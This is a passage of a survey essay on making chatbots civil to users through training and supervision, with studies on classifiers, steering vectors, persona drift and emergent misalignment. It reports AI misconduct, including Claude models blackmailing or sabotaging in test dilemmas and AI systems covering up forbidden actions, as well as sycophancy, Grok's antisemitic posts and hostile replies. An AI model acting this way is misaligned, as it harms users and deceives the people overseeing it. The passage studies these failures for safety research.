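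Xu and colleagues wrote that a two-stage chatbot graded by its own classifier "will appear to be perfect", and that its grade under a different classifier depends largely on how similar the two classifiers are. They therefore relied on people alone to judge the safety of the two-stage systems.

Their trained models show that a classifier and human judges can disagree widely. The classifier flagged only 0.1% of the Reddit replies from a baked-in model trained from scratch, yet people rejected 31.7% of its replies to provocation. They also trained a small model to write in a requested style. Asking for "calm" cut flagged replies to Reddit threads from 16.1% to 3.8%, but when the model was provoked, people accepted 60.0% of its calm replies and 62.2% of those with no requested style. Some of the difference arose because the provocation dialogues were harder than the Reddit threads. Still, a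 developer who looked only at the classifier's figures would have thought the calm style worked.

The same difficulty affects an otherwise very clean comparison. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) used one Anthropic preference model both as a supervisor and for training. As a supervisor, it ranked 16 drafts from a prompted language model and passed on the two least harmful. It also supplied the reward for reinforcement learning, which started from the same prompted model. Crowdworkers tried to make the systems say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things" without knowing which one they had been given.

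The attackers rated the supervised model the hardest to provoke, but the preference model scored the supervised and trained models level at 52 billion parameters. Both methods optimised for that score, so the attackers' ratings are better evidence, though still not very good. When others reread a sample of the conversations, agreement on whether an attack had succeeded was only moderate (a kappa of 0.49 for a yes-or-no judgement). The researchers also thought the supervised model tended to avoid harm by being evasive. It needs sixteen drafts for every reply.

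### A newer comparison with outside judges

BlenderBot and GPT-2 are small and primitive by today's standards. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* allows a more recent comparison, although it presents the two approaches as separate applications and doesn't compare them itself. Both experiments used Qwen3-4B as the main model and a version of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard to guide it, and the unmodified model's scores are the same in both.

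For training, the guard's verdict became part of a reward. With h as the score from a separate model of helpfulness, the reward was

- min(−10, h) if the guard found the reply or the reasoning before it unsafe,
- min(−5, h) if the reply was a refusal,
- h otherwise.

The penalty for refusing matters a great deal. When the Qwen team rewarded safety alone, the model refused 96.6% of the test prompts. With the full reward, which also penalizes refusals, it refused 5.3%, less than before training.

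For supervision, a streaming version of the guard checked the unmodified model's reply token by token. When it found a problem, the program went back and had the model try again, up to five times. Users waited for an average of 70 extra tokens, or 101 when the model reasoned before answering. Two other models judged the results because the team didn't want to use the guard to evaluate its own work.

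| | Safe according to Qwen3-235B | Safe according to WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| **Without reasoning** | | |
| Untouched | 47.5% | 64.7% |
| Trained | 86.5% | 98.1% |
| Supervised | 85.7% | 95.7% |
| **With reasoning** | | |
| Untouched | 43.8% | 59.0% |
| Trained | 83.4% | 97.4% |
| Supervised | 72.0% | 88.9% |

The two approaches did almost equally well with reasoning switched off, but constitutional training did clearly better with it switched on. The training prompts came from the same collection as the test prompts, which gave training some advantage. Training also lowered the model's score on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, from 55.9% to 51.2% with reasoning switched on. The prompts were attempts to get harmful help, so the experiment provides little evidence about hostile responses.

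### The experiment nobody has reported

None of these studies separately counts replies that insult, threaten, belittle or mock the user. Facebook's judges counted anything offensive, Perspective measures toxicity regardless of its target, and the Qwen team's judges counted harm of every kind. Other recent results cover only one of the two approaches. *SafeWork-R1* (2025) reports that a supervisor choosing among possible next steps raised a model's safety score from 77.1 to 93.8, but this doesn't show whether more training would have raised it as much.

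A proper test would change one factor at a time. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) notes that published comparisons of guard models usually change several at once, such as the base model, the training data and the training method. A comparison between a guard model and a trained chatbot could easily have the same flaw.

Researchers could start with one current open-weight model, one constitution about how to treat users, and one judge model that applies it. The judge would supply the reward for training one copy of the main model. A second copy would go without this training, and the judge would block any of its replies that violated the constitution. A third would also go without the training, and a rewriter would revise its replies using the judge's critiques. These three, plus a fourth copy with neither the training nor a supervisor, would then reply in the same conversations.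 In some, a customer would grow more abusive over a dozen turns. In others, nothing would provoke the model, as in the homework session that ended with Gemini's "Please die". The rest would be friendly and blunt, to reveal false alarms.

People who don't know which system wrote a reply would read the whole conversation and judge whether the reply is hostile to the user and whether it deals with what the user asked. The second criterion would stop a system from winning by changing the subject. The judge model would take no part in the scoring, and the researchers would record each system's delay and how much computation it uses.

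The test would need about 2,300 independent replies from each system to have an 80% chance of telling a hostility rate of 2% from one of 1%, and about 23,500 to have the same chance of telling 0.2% from 0.1%. Facebook's 180 dialogues were enough to detect a gap of 12 points, but at rates of 2% and 1% they would yield, on average, only about four hostile replies from one system and two from the other.

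## Does a trained tone last in new situations?

In July 2025, a change of instructions was enough to make an already trained chatbot hostile. Grok, which Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". According to xAI's timeline, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), a software update at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July added a set of outdated instructions to Grok's usual ones. They stayed in force for 16 hours, until xAI temporarily switched the chatbot off.

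To find the cause, xAI varied the instructions and compared the results. Willison (2025) reprints the three lines xAI blamed. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand a post's tone and "Reflect that in your response", and the third told it to reply "just like a human" and be engaging. xAI said these lines led Grok to put engagement ahead of its core values and to reinforce whatever users had already expressed in a thread, including hate speech.

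Models tend to copy a user's tone even without being instructed to, as Microsoft found with Bing. Antisemitic posts are mostly toxic text about third parties, but the instruction to reflect tone could just as easily produce responses that are hostile to the user. A shop's chatbot that followed it might well answer "you useless machine" with "Maybe learn to read the form before blaming me."

xAI blamed the instructions and not the underlying model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. Musk gave a different account on 12 July. He had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", as Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI Apologizes for Grok's Antisemitic Rants That Praised Hitler* (2025) reports.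 Both could be right, since instructions bring out manners that a model has already learned. xAI removed the old instructions and published the new ones. Outsiders can now check them for similar lines, but the change did nothing to make the model itself harder to redirect.

Grok is a single case with no measured rate of bad replies. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) measured a related weakness in three open-weight models. The models gave harmful replies to 0.5–4.5% of harmful questions asked directly. The rate rose to 65.3–88.5% when an instruction first assigned the model a character likely to comply, such as an eco-extremist. These instructions came from a collection of deliberate attacks, so an ordinary operator's prompt should raise the rate much less. The small models in *Open Character Training* mostly kept their trained personas when instructed to drop any role-play.

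### Narrow training with broad effects

Many businesses fine-tune models on their own data. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that this can make a model behave badly on subjects unrelated to that data, an effect they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security hole. The resulting model gave malicious replies to questions that had nothing to do with programming.

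*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes two controls that had no such effect: fine-tuning on secure code, and fine-tuning on insecure code presented as educational. Insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause it. The model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would give insecure code to a user who hadn't asked for it.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the experiment and extended it to bad advice on eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. They tested each model on 44 of Betley and colleagues' questions. They counted a reply as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. A GPT-4o model fine-tuned on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly.

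In one run, the model fine-tuned on insecure code scored above 10% for misalignment, and bad advice led to higher scores than bad code. Models fine-tuned on correct code or advice did not become misaligned. Wang and colleagues also cite Turner and colleagues, who got 40% misaligned replies from models with as few as 14 billion parameters, but used Betley and colleagues' more lenient grading. None of these figures is a hostility rate, because they include replies that don't insult the user, such as advice to rob a bank, and exclude replies that are merely sarcastic.

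Earlier safety training did little to prevent misalignment when the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o. The normal model and a version that had never learned to refuse harmful requests became misaligned to a similar degree. Safety training helped more when the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward a different model, o3-mini, for wrong answers.

A business would need a lot of bad data to cause misalignment by accident. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice in the training data was subtly wrong, or when 75% of the code was insecure. But GPT-4o also became mildly incoherent and misaligned after five to ten steps of fine-tuning on harmless text written by people. A shop that fine-tunes its chatbot on transcripts from its support staff should test the chatbot's tone again afterwards, even if the staff were polite.

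### The toxic persona

Wang and colleagues examined GPT-4o's activations to find out why bad code would make a model malicious. Activations are the numbers that the network computes for each token as it processes text. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks each activation into a few features from a set of 2.1 million. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of possible activations and often to something people can recognise, such as sarcasm.

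The researchers first picked out 1,000 features that had become more active after the bad fine-tuning. Then they added each one to the activations of the original GPT-4o to see whether it caused misalignment, and subtracted the strongest ones from the activations of the misaligned models to see whether that reduced it. Of the ten features that stood out, the strongest was most active on toxic speech by morally dubious characters, so they named it the "toxic persona". Several others involved sarcasm, and one responded to scathing reviews and was associated with words such as "pathetic".

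This suggests that fine-tuning on bad answers can reduce the loss by strengthening one of the unpleasant characters that the model learned in pretraining, along with that character's other habits. If so, the same character could lead the model to give malicious advice and to show contempt for the user, though the experiment didn't count insults.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) found a similar pattern in four open-weight models. Bad fine-tuning strengthened features for sarcasm and manipulation and weakened those for the assistant's identity. Strengthening a single feature in a well-behaved model produced misaligned replies up to 62% of the time. The researchers searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and found stories about villains and domination.

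The damage was easy to reverse, at least on the main test. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code, and its score fell to 0.1%. Fine-tuning on a similar amount of good health advice lowered the score to 0.5%. On a broader set of tests, some bad behaviour had not returned to its original level after 180 steps.

The toxic persona also gave an early warning. It became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, even though the models still scored 0% on the 44 questions. A developer who looks only at replies could miss this change.

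### Finding a direction for a trait

A sparse autoencoder produces millions of features, which researchers have to search. Persona vectors, which Anthropic's researchers introduced in 2025, instead start from a named trait. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that the method needs only a plain-language description of the trait.

For belittling, a program would have the model answer the same questions under two kinds of instruction, one asking it to belittle the user and the other asking it to be respectful. It would then average the activations for each group of replies and subtract:

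v = mean activation when belittling − mean activation when respectful

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, with averages of (4, 1) for belittling replies and (1, 1) for respectful ones. Then v is (3, 0), and only the first number matters for this trait. If a new draft gives (3, 5), its position along v is 3, closer to the belittling average of 4 than to the respectful average of 1. A monitor could raise an alarm. A program could also shift the trait as the model writes, by changing each activation h to

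h′ = h + αv

With α = −0.5, the draft's activation becomes (1.5, 5), much closer to the respectful average. This requires no retraining, and it can counteract a trait that fine-tuning accidentally introduced.

Real activations have thousands of numbers, and a direction for one trait can overlap with directions for others, so strong steering has side effects. Wang and colleagues had to limit how strongly they steered to keep incoherent replies to 10% or fewer. Lu and colleagues found that steering towards the assistant's usual character greatly reduced harmful replies but slightly increased refusals in some models. Steering far in the opposite direction made two of the three models write mystical, theatrical prose.

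### Drift during a conversation

Lu and colleagues had each model play up to 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, to find the direction in its activations that corresponds to the default assistant. They subtracted the average activation across these roles from the average when the model responded as the default assistant, and called the result the Assistant Axis. In Llama 3.3 70B, the traits least like the default assistant included "petty", "irreverent" and "sarcastic", so drifting away from the assistant could well make a model more likely to mock people.

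The researchers then had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, 100 for each of four subjects. The tested models stayed close to their usual character when helping with code or writing, but drifted much further from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI. In one case study, a simulated user in distress talked to Llama without trying to provoke it, and Llama drifted steadily until it encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts.

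The content of the user's latest message predicted much of the variation in the next reply's position on the axis (R² between 0.53 and 0.77, where 1 is perfect prediction), but little of the change from the previous reply (R² of 0.10). Lu and colleagues conclude that the latest message matters more than the model's previous position. If they're right, a long conversation doesn't cause drift by itself, and a practical question about the order might bring a drifting chatbot back. But users react to earlier replies, so a conversation can still get steadily worse. A model can also drift without a user. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Li and colleagues in which LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself.

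Drift from the assistant persona makes harmful replies more likely but doesn't determine them. When Lu and colleagues gave a model a role and then asked a harmful question, its distance from that persona correlated only moderately with harmful replies (0.39 to 0.52). The "angel" and "demon" roles were about equally distant, but the demon gave more harmful replies. A monitor that measures only this distance might therefore flag a kind but eccentric character as readily as a cruel one.

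To limit drift, Lu and colleagues used activation capping, which leaves activations alone until they fall below a threshold τ on the axis:

h′ = h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis, scaled to length 1, and h·v is the activation's position along it. If τ is 10 and the position is 12, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If the position is 7, the minimum is −3, so the program adds 3v, which raises the position to 10.

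Capping reduced harmful replies to the persona attacks by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and a few scores rose slightly. This is better than expected given the side effects of steering, but the researchers used the same tests to choose the settings, so the result is probably slightly inflated. Capping would also hinder an operator who wanted the model to play a sarcastic bartender. None of the four subjects was a quarrel, so the study doesn't show how far an assistant drifts when insulted.

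### Can training carry over?

Two Anthropic publications from 2026 seem to disagree about whether training can make good behaviour last in new situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) is more hopeful. Its main tests were fictional dilemmas in which Claude, working as an agent, could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Kutasov and colleagues trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4 on different data and measured how often each one misbehaved.

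| Training data | Amount, in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the right action | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the right action and better ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data was as effective as 28 times as much data resembling the test. Training on it also produced the best overall behaviour in a separate automated audit, where training on cases like the test had not reduced misbehaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such cases, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

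The quality of the advice mattered a lot. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each reply to fit the relevant part of its constitution, much as in the revision stage of Constitutional AI. When the researchers skipped this step, misbehaviour rose to 19%.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs. In one experiment, this cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Some of the stories showed an AI setting boundaries and staying calm in difficult conversations, and many were about ordinary but challenging exchanges with users. Such stories are close to what a developer would want for the angry customer, but the researchers measured blackmail and other misconduct, not rudeness. In tests on a smaller Claude model, the benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

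Lindsey (2026) is more pessimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, written for Anthropic's interpretability team in December, Lindsey says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions cases in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic had used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* on every production model since Opus 4.5, so those methods evidently didn't rule out serious misbehaviour in newer models.

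The two accounts are compatible if good generalisation is possible but uncommon. Lindsey's word "often" allows for some successes. Kutasov and colleagues found their best dataset after trying many variants, and their first attempt generalised poorly, cutting misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%.

A model's existing idea of its own character may explain some of the difference. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a written specification before fine-tuning them. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which specification the documents described. Similarly, a model trained on polite answers to angry customers could learn "be polite to customers", "give in to angry people" or "treat everyone with respect". Only the last lesson would keep it from mocking a student who asks for help with homework.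 Documents that explain the reasons for the polite answers might help the model learn that lesson.

Training aimed at a particular failure can also improve behaviour beyond the cases it was designed for, though. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods for ten known failures, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents hadn't optimised for, in audits with several turns, and on larger models. So the main problem with training on cases like the test may be that a model can handle them by learning something shallow, rather than the similarity itself. To settle this, researchers would need to put many training methods through the same tests, from situations close to the training data to very distant ones, and report the failures as well as the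 best results.

### Relying on training alone

A developer who relies on training alone should test the chatbot in situations that the training left out. If a shop trains its chatbot on complaints about wrong orders and then finds no hostility in its replies to more of these complaints, the shop still knows little about how the chatbot would behave in a long argument over a refund. The shop could keep refund disputes out of the training data and use them only for testing. A drop in hostility in those disputes would be much better evidence that the chatbot had learned to treat people respectfully.

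The tests should also use the chatbot's real name and full instructions. In one of Kutasov and colleagues' dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. They think the different name partly detached the model from the character it had learned in safety training. A shop that calls its chatbot Max might lose some of that training's benefit, although nobody seems to have tested this for tone.

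A model should be tested again after any later change to its instructions or weights. A few lines in Grok's instructions changed its behaviour overnight, and fine-tuning can alter a model's character before the change shows in its replies.

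## What should replace a hostile reply, and can a model become too gentle?

Someone has to decide what a chatbot should do instead of insulting the user, because in training the preference model has to reward a better kind of reply, and in supervision the rewriter has to produce one. There are at least seven candidate replies to the customer who wrote "You got my order wrong again, you useless machine".

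| Kind of reply | Example |
|---|---|
| Stock reply | "Sorry, I can't help with that." |
| Change of subject | "Would you like to see our new jackets?" |
| Apology | "I'm so sorry about that." |
| Empathy | "It's frustrating when the wrong size turns up." |
| Stated boundary | "I'm happy to sort this out, but please leave out the insults." |
| Counter-attack | "Maybe learn to read the form before blaming me." |
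| Ending the conversation | "I'm closing this chat now." |

The customer would not learn from any of these examples that the form lists a medium. A chatbot can add that information to some of them, and adding it may matter more than the choice of opening.

### Early experiments on answering abuse

Researchers began comparing such replies when most chatbots and voice assistants still relied on fixed answers. *SaFeRDialogues* (Ung, Xu and Boureau, 2021) cites Chin and Yi (2019) and Chin and colleagues (2020), who studied how people react when an assistant disengages, apologises or counter-attacks. In the 2020 experiment, 98 people directed insults, threats or swearing at three voice assistants. One assistant avoided the matter, one answered with empathy and one counter-attacked. People felt less angry and more guilty after talking to the empathetic assistant than to either of the others. However,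 the experiment required them to be abusive, and the researchers measured their feelings, not whether they stopped.

Curry and Rieser (2019) asked crowdworkers to rate how appropriately various systems responded to abuse. Polite refusals consistently scored well, while ratings of other strategies depended on the rater's age and the severity of the abuse. The raters were onlookers, who may be more patient with a chatbot than the person arguing with it.

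Paranjape and colleagues (2020) ran a chatbot that talked to the public through Amazon's Alexa, and counted how often offensive users were offensive again after different replies. Declining to discuss the remark, using the person's name and changing the subject reduced repeat offences more than empathy or a counter-attack did. Using the name backfired when the chatbot also asked why the person had made the remark, perhaps because that sounded confrontational.

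Empathy was best at improving users' feelings, a polite change of subject was best at reducing repeat offences, and none of the experiments favoured a counter-attack. The first two results may both be right, because someone who swears at a smart speaker out of boredom loses nothing when it changes the subject. An angry customer has a problem to solve, and changing the subject would probably make things worse.

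### Teaching a chatbot to take criticism

A chatbot also needs a good reply when a user objects to something offensive it has said. Chatbots trained on internet arguments often defended themselves, and the defense could be hostile too. When a person told BlenderBot that there was no need to attack someone for thinking differently, it denied attacking anyone and then added, "I think you're a loser."

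Ung and colleagues collected examples of a better reaction. They started with dialogues in which crowdworkers had provoked Facebook's bots and took 7,049 short excerpts that each ended in an unsafe remark. One group of workers wrote objections to the remarks, and another wrote replies that accepted the objection politely and moved the conversation in a friendlier direction. The researchers checked the 11,246 replies and kept 7,881. They then fine-tuned BlenderBot on a mixture of the resulting dialogues and ordinary conversation.

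The share of BlenderBot's replies that apologised for an unsafe remark rose from 19.2% to about 90%. Human raters compared the new model's replies with other systems' replies and chose the reply they thought more likely to lead to a civil conversation.

| Compared with | Share preferring the new model |
|---|---|
| Original BlenderBot | 83% |
| BlenderBot with a supervisor that changes the subject | 81% |
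| Replies written by people | 58% (not statistically significant) |

The supervised version attacked the user less often than the other existing models did, but raters still classed nearly 10% of its replies as attacks. It also ignored the objection more often than any other system. Changing the subject can look evasive when the user has just raised a fair complaint, which helps explain why raters preferred an apology here.

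The apologies could easily spread to conversations that didn't call for them. In one version, ordinary training conversations began with a description of a persona, while the apologetic ones didn't. The model apparently learned to treat a missing persona as a cue to apologise. It said "sorry" in 25% of its replies to general conversation, and only 40% of those apologies were appropriate, so about 15% of its replies contained a needless apology. A developer who adds examples of calm answers to abuse should make them resemble the other training data in everything except the abuse, or the model may learn the wrong cue.

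### Do apologies make users angrier?

Apologising for a genuine insult is easy to defend. Apologising to a user who is angry about a mistake is harder to judge. In conversations from 2023, Zeng and colleagues examined 721,020 pairs, each consisting of a model's reply and the user's next message. Their list of hostile phrases flagged 3.16% of messages that followed an apology and 1.66% of those that followed other replies. In terms of odds, the chance of hostility divided by the chance of none, the ratio is

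odds ratio = (0.0316 / 0.9684) / (0.0166 / 0.9834) ≈ 1.9

The exact figure was 1.94. It fell as the researchers allowed for other differences between the conversations.

| What the calculation allows for | Odds ratio for an apology |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 1.94 |
| Refusals, hedging, length of the reply and of the conversation, and position in it | 1.56 |
| All of these, plus hostility in the user's previous message | 1.25 |

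The last step makes a large difference because users who have just been hostile are very likely to be hostile again, but some association remains. OpenAI's moderation tool, which makes different mistakes from the phrase list, gave a larger final ratio of 1.64. Zeng and colleagues also found the pattern in 20 of the 23 models they could test separately, and it remained when they left out refusals.

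Yet models that apologised more received less hostility overall. Across 24 models, a model's apology rate correlated at −0.47 (95% interval −0.74 to −0.08) with the hostility that followed its replies.

Both results could arise even if apologies had no effect on users. Suppose 4% of messages are hostile after an exchange goes wrong and 1% after a smooth one, whether or not the model apologises. 10% of Model A's exchanges go wrong, and it apologises in 90% of those. 30% of Model B's exchanges go wrong, and it apologises in 20% of those. Neither model apologises when an exchange goes smoothly.

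| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of replies with an apology | 9% | 6% |
| Hostility after an apology | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Hostility after other replies | 1.0% | 1.8% |
| Hostility overall | 1.3% | 1.9% |

Within each model's conversations, users are more hostile after an apology, because the model apologizes when an exchange has gone wrong. Model A still receives less hostility overall because it makes fewer mistakes. Interpreting these figures causally would lead to the contradictory conclusion that apologies both provoke and calm users.

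In the real data, different models also attracted different users. Hostility in users' opening messages varied much more between models than hostility after a reply. People may choose an uncensored model partly to abuse it. Chatbot Arena's users may also behave differently from a shop's customers. To measure the effect of an apology, researchers would have to add or omit one at random in otherwise identical replies, and Zeng and colleagues say this experiment is still needed.

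They suspect that models learn to offer a brief apology instead of a solution. In a sample of 60 replies that their software had marked as apologies, 53 were apologies, and about 57% of those only deflected the complaint. They advise treating an apology that merely deflects as a sign that the answer needs to improve. That seems sensible whether or not their suspicion is right. An apology alone leaves the customer with the wrong size, and a third in a row could well annoy a patient person. If the shop made the mistake, the obvious reply is a short apology followed by an exchange, but if the customer filled in the form wrongly, it would be false to apologize for a mistake by the shop.

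### Ending the conversation

Sometimes nothing the chatbot writes will help. In August 2025, Anthropic let two of its models end conversations in its consumer chat apps (*Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset*, 2025). Claude is supposed to do this only when several attempts to redirect the user have failed and there is no hope of a productive exchange, or when the user asks it to. It is not supposed to when users might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. This exception is important because someone in a crisis may also be abusive, and ending the chat could hurt them as much as an insult would.

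The user can't add messages to the ended conversation but can immediately start another, or edit an earlier message and continue from there. A new chat should also reduce tone-copying. Anthropic developed the feature mainly because Claude might have welfare. In tests before release, Claude Opus 4 showed what Anthropic calls a "pattern of apparent distress" with users who sought harmful content. Anthropic says it remains highly uncertain about the moral status of language models.

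The threshold seems to be high. When a reporter for The Decoder tried to trigger the feature, Claude "just kept chatting", though that is only one attempt. A high threshold suits customer service, where closing the chat on an angry customer would leave the complaint unresolved.

Anthropic went further by changing its *Usage Policy* to prohibit "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". It announced the change on 8 October 2026 in its *2026 Usage Policy update*, and the rule took effect on 12 November. The policy also covers people who use other companies' products built on Claude, so the rule could apply to customers of a shop that uses such a product. Anthropic may warn users it suspects of violating any of its rules, or restrict, suspend or end their access.

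Anthropic's rule against abusing Claude is unlikely to affect angry customers. CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026) quotes the company as limiting the rule to extreme cases in which users are repeatedly cruel "with no discernible purpose". Ordinary frustration, pushback, dark creative themes and research on models are exempt. Kimmins's *AI Giant Bans Users Who Bully Its Chatbot* (2026) reports that ending the chat remains the main means of enforcement and that Anthropic hasn't made clear how it will tell frustration from cruelty. A supervisor model faces the same problem when it has to tell bluntness from belittling in another model's replies.

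The rule might prevent some hostile responses by removing some of the worst provocation. It can't do much about everyday provocation because it exempts most angry users, and it would not have prevented unprovoked replies such as Gemini's "Please die".

### When extra warmth costs accuracy

To avoid hostility, a developer might make a model as warm as possible. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) tested how this affects a model's answers. They had a language model rewrite the replies in existing chatbot conversations to be warmer, then fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations.

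The researchers told the rewriting model to use caring language, reassure the user, validate the user's feelings and sound like a trusted friend. They also told it to add little to the length and to "preserve all factual details", so they were not deliberately teaching the models anything false.

They compared the warm models with the originals on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medical questions. Their headline figure is a rise in error rates of 10 to 30 percentage points, but the average rise across all the tests was about 7 points, and about 12 when the user's message expressed sadness. The warm models were also more likely to agree with a user's false belief. Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026), announcing the Nature version of the study, put this increase at 40%. This is a relative increase, so a model that originally agreed with 20% of false beliefs would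 now agree with 28%.

Fine-tuning of any kind can damage a model, so as a control the researchers trained some of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a colder style. These models made about as many errors as the originals or fewer. The warm models did about as well as before on most standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, which suggests that they had kept their abilities but used them less reliably in conversation. The most likely explanation is that warmth and agreement go together in human writing. People often let a mistake pass when they are comforting a friend, and a model that learns their warm manner may also learn this habit.

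The effect is not inevitable. Of the three small models that Maiya and colleagues trained on a loving persona, only one lost much accuracy on common falsehoods.

The study by Ibrahim and colleagues is a warning about making replies warmer than usual. It did not test removing insults from hostile models, so it doesn't support leaving hostile replies alone. The cold models kept their accuracy, so a reply evidently doesn't need to be affectionate to be correct. For example, "The form lists a medium, so the warehouse sent a medium" is neither affectionate nor hostile. For a shop, removing contempt without adding warmth looks like the safer target. A service for lonely or grieving people has better reasons to want warmth, but the extra errors were also most common for such users.

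### The flattering GPT-4o

OpenAI made a similar mistake in a product with hundreds of millions of users. An update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and told them what they wanted to hear. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In its 2 May account of the failure, OpenAI wrote that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

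OpenAI blamed a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer a more agreeable answer, and OpenAI thought the new reward had weakened the main one, which had been limiting sycophancy. Over-trained constitutional models similarly added stock phrases of comfort to their replies, but their reward came from a feedback model instead of users.

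The usual tests did not catch the problem. Automated evaluations looked good, and users in a trial of the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It later said that this was the wrong decision and that it would treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release.

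A count of hostile responses would not have caught the flattery either, because a flattering model would score very well on it. Such a model might tell the angry customer, "You're absolutely right, we keep letting you down!" even though the warehouse had followed the form. The customer would probably rate this reply higher than the correction, at least until the next order arrived in the wrong size. So any test for hostility needs a second test in which the user is angry and mistaken, and the model passes only if it is both civil and correct.

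### What a civil model should still be able to say

A developer can avoid much of this by defining hostility narrowly. A careless judge can mistake four kinds of reply for hostile ones. The examples below are invented.

| Situation | Acceptable | Hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Bluntness | "The form lists a medium." | "The form lists a medium, as anyone can see." |
| Disagreement | "No, the warehouse sent what the form asked for." | "No, and you'd know that if you could read." |
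| Harsh feedback on request | "Your opening paragraph is dull and never mentions the job." | "No wonder nobody hires you." |
| Fiction | A pirate in the user's story calls the captain a coward. | The model adds that the user writes like a coward too. |

The acceptable replies may still disappoint the user, but they differ from the hostile ones in their target: they criticise a claim, a piece of work or a character in a story. The wording can be almost the same, as in the first row, where only a sneer at the end makes a blunt reply hostile.

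The right reply also depends on what the user asked for. A user who asks for brutal feedback on a cover letter has accepted harsh words about the letter, but probably not about their chances in life. A user who asks the model to "roast" them wants mockery. A roast meets the literal definition of a hostile response, so a developer who permits it has to make an explicit exception. The exception should end when the user stops enjoying the roast, so a request made ten messages ago isn't enough to justify continuing.

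In constitutional training, the principle could read: "Choose the reply that treats the user with more respect. Do not prefer a reply because it is softer, apologises or agrees with the user. Criticism that the user requested, and insults between characters in a story, are not disrespectful." The second sentence does the most to prevent sycophancy. A feedback model told only to prefer the kinder reply might well choose the flattering "You're absolutely right, we keep letting you down!" over the plain correction about the medium. The longer principle gives it no reason to do so, and a separate judgement of accuracy would favour the correction.

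The principle helps only if the training prompts contain such cases. If every prompt is an insult from a user who is right, the model never gets a reward for disagreeing politely. The developer would also want prompts from mistaken users, requests for tough criticism and scenes with unpleasant characters. A developer who uses small true-or-false checks, as Mu and colleagues did, could add "The reply accepts a claim that the order record contradicts" and give it a negative weight. That would penalise flattery directly without making the chatbot less polite.

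A supervisor that receives the whole conversation can apply the same distinctions to each draft. Its instructions could have it work through a few questions:

- Are the harsh words aimed at the user, or at a claim, a piece of work or a character?
- Did the user ask for them, and does the request still stand?
- Would the reply keep all its useful content if they were removed?

The remark about learning to read targets the user, who didn't ask for it, and removing it would lose nothing useful. Removing the criticism from a harsh comment on the cover letter would remove the feedback the user wanted. A gate without access to the conversation can't determine whether the user asked for harshness, so it will raise false alarms for users who asked for frankness.

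A rewriter also needs an instruction to change only the words that insult the user and to keep every fact, disagreement and refusal. Otherwise it may improve the tone by dropping the reply's point, as one rewrite in *N-Critics* did. To check for this, the shop could have a model list the factual claims in the draft and in the revision, then compare the two lists. The program should reject the revision if "the form lists a medium" has disappeared, or if "we made a mistake" has appeared without support in the order record.

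## Can training and supervision be combined?

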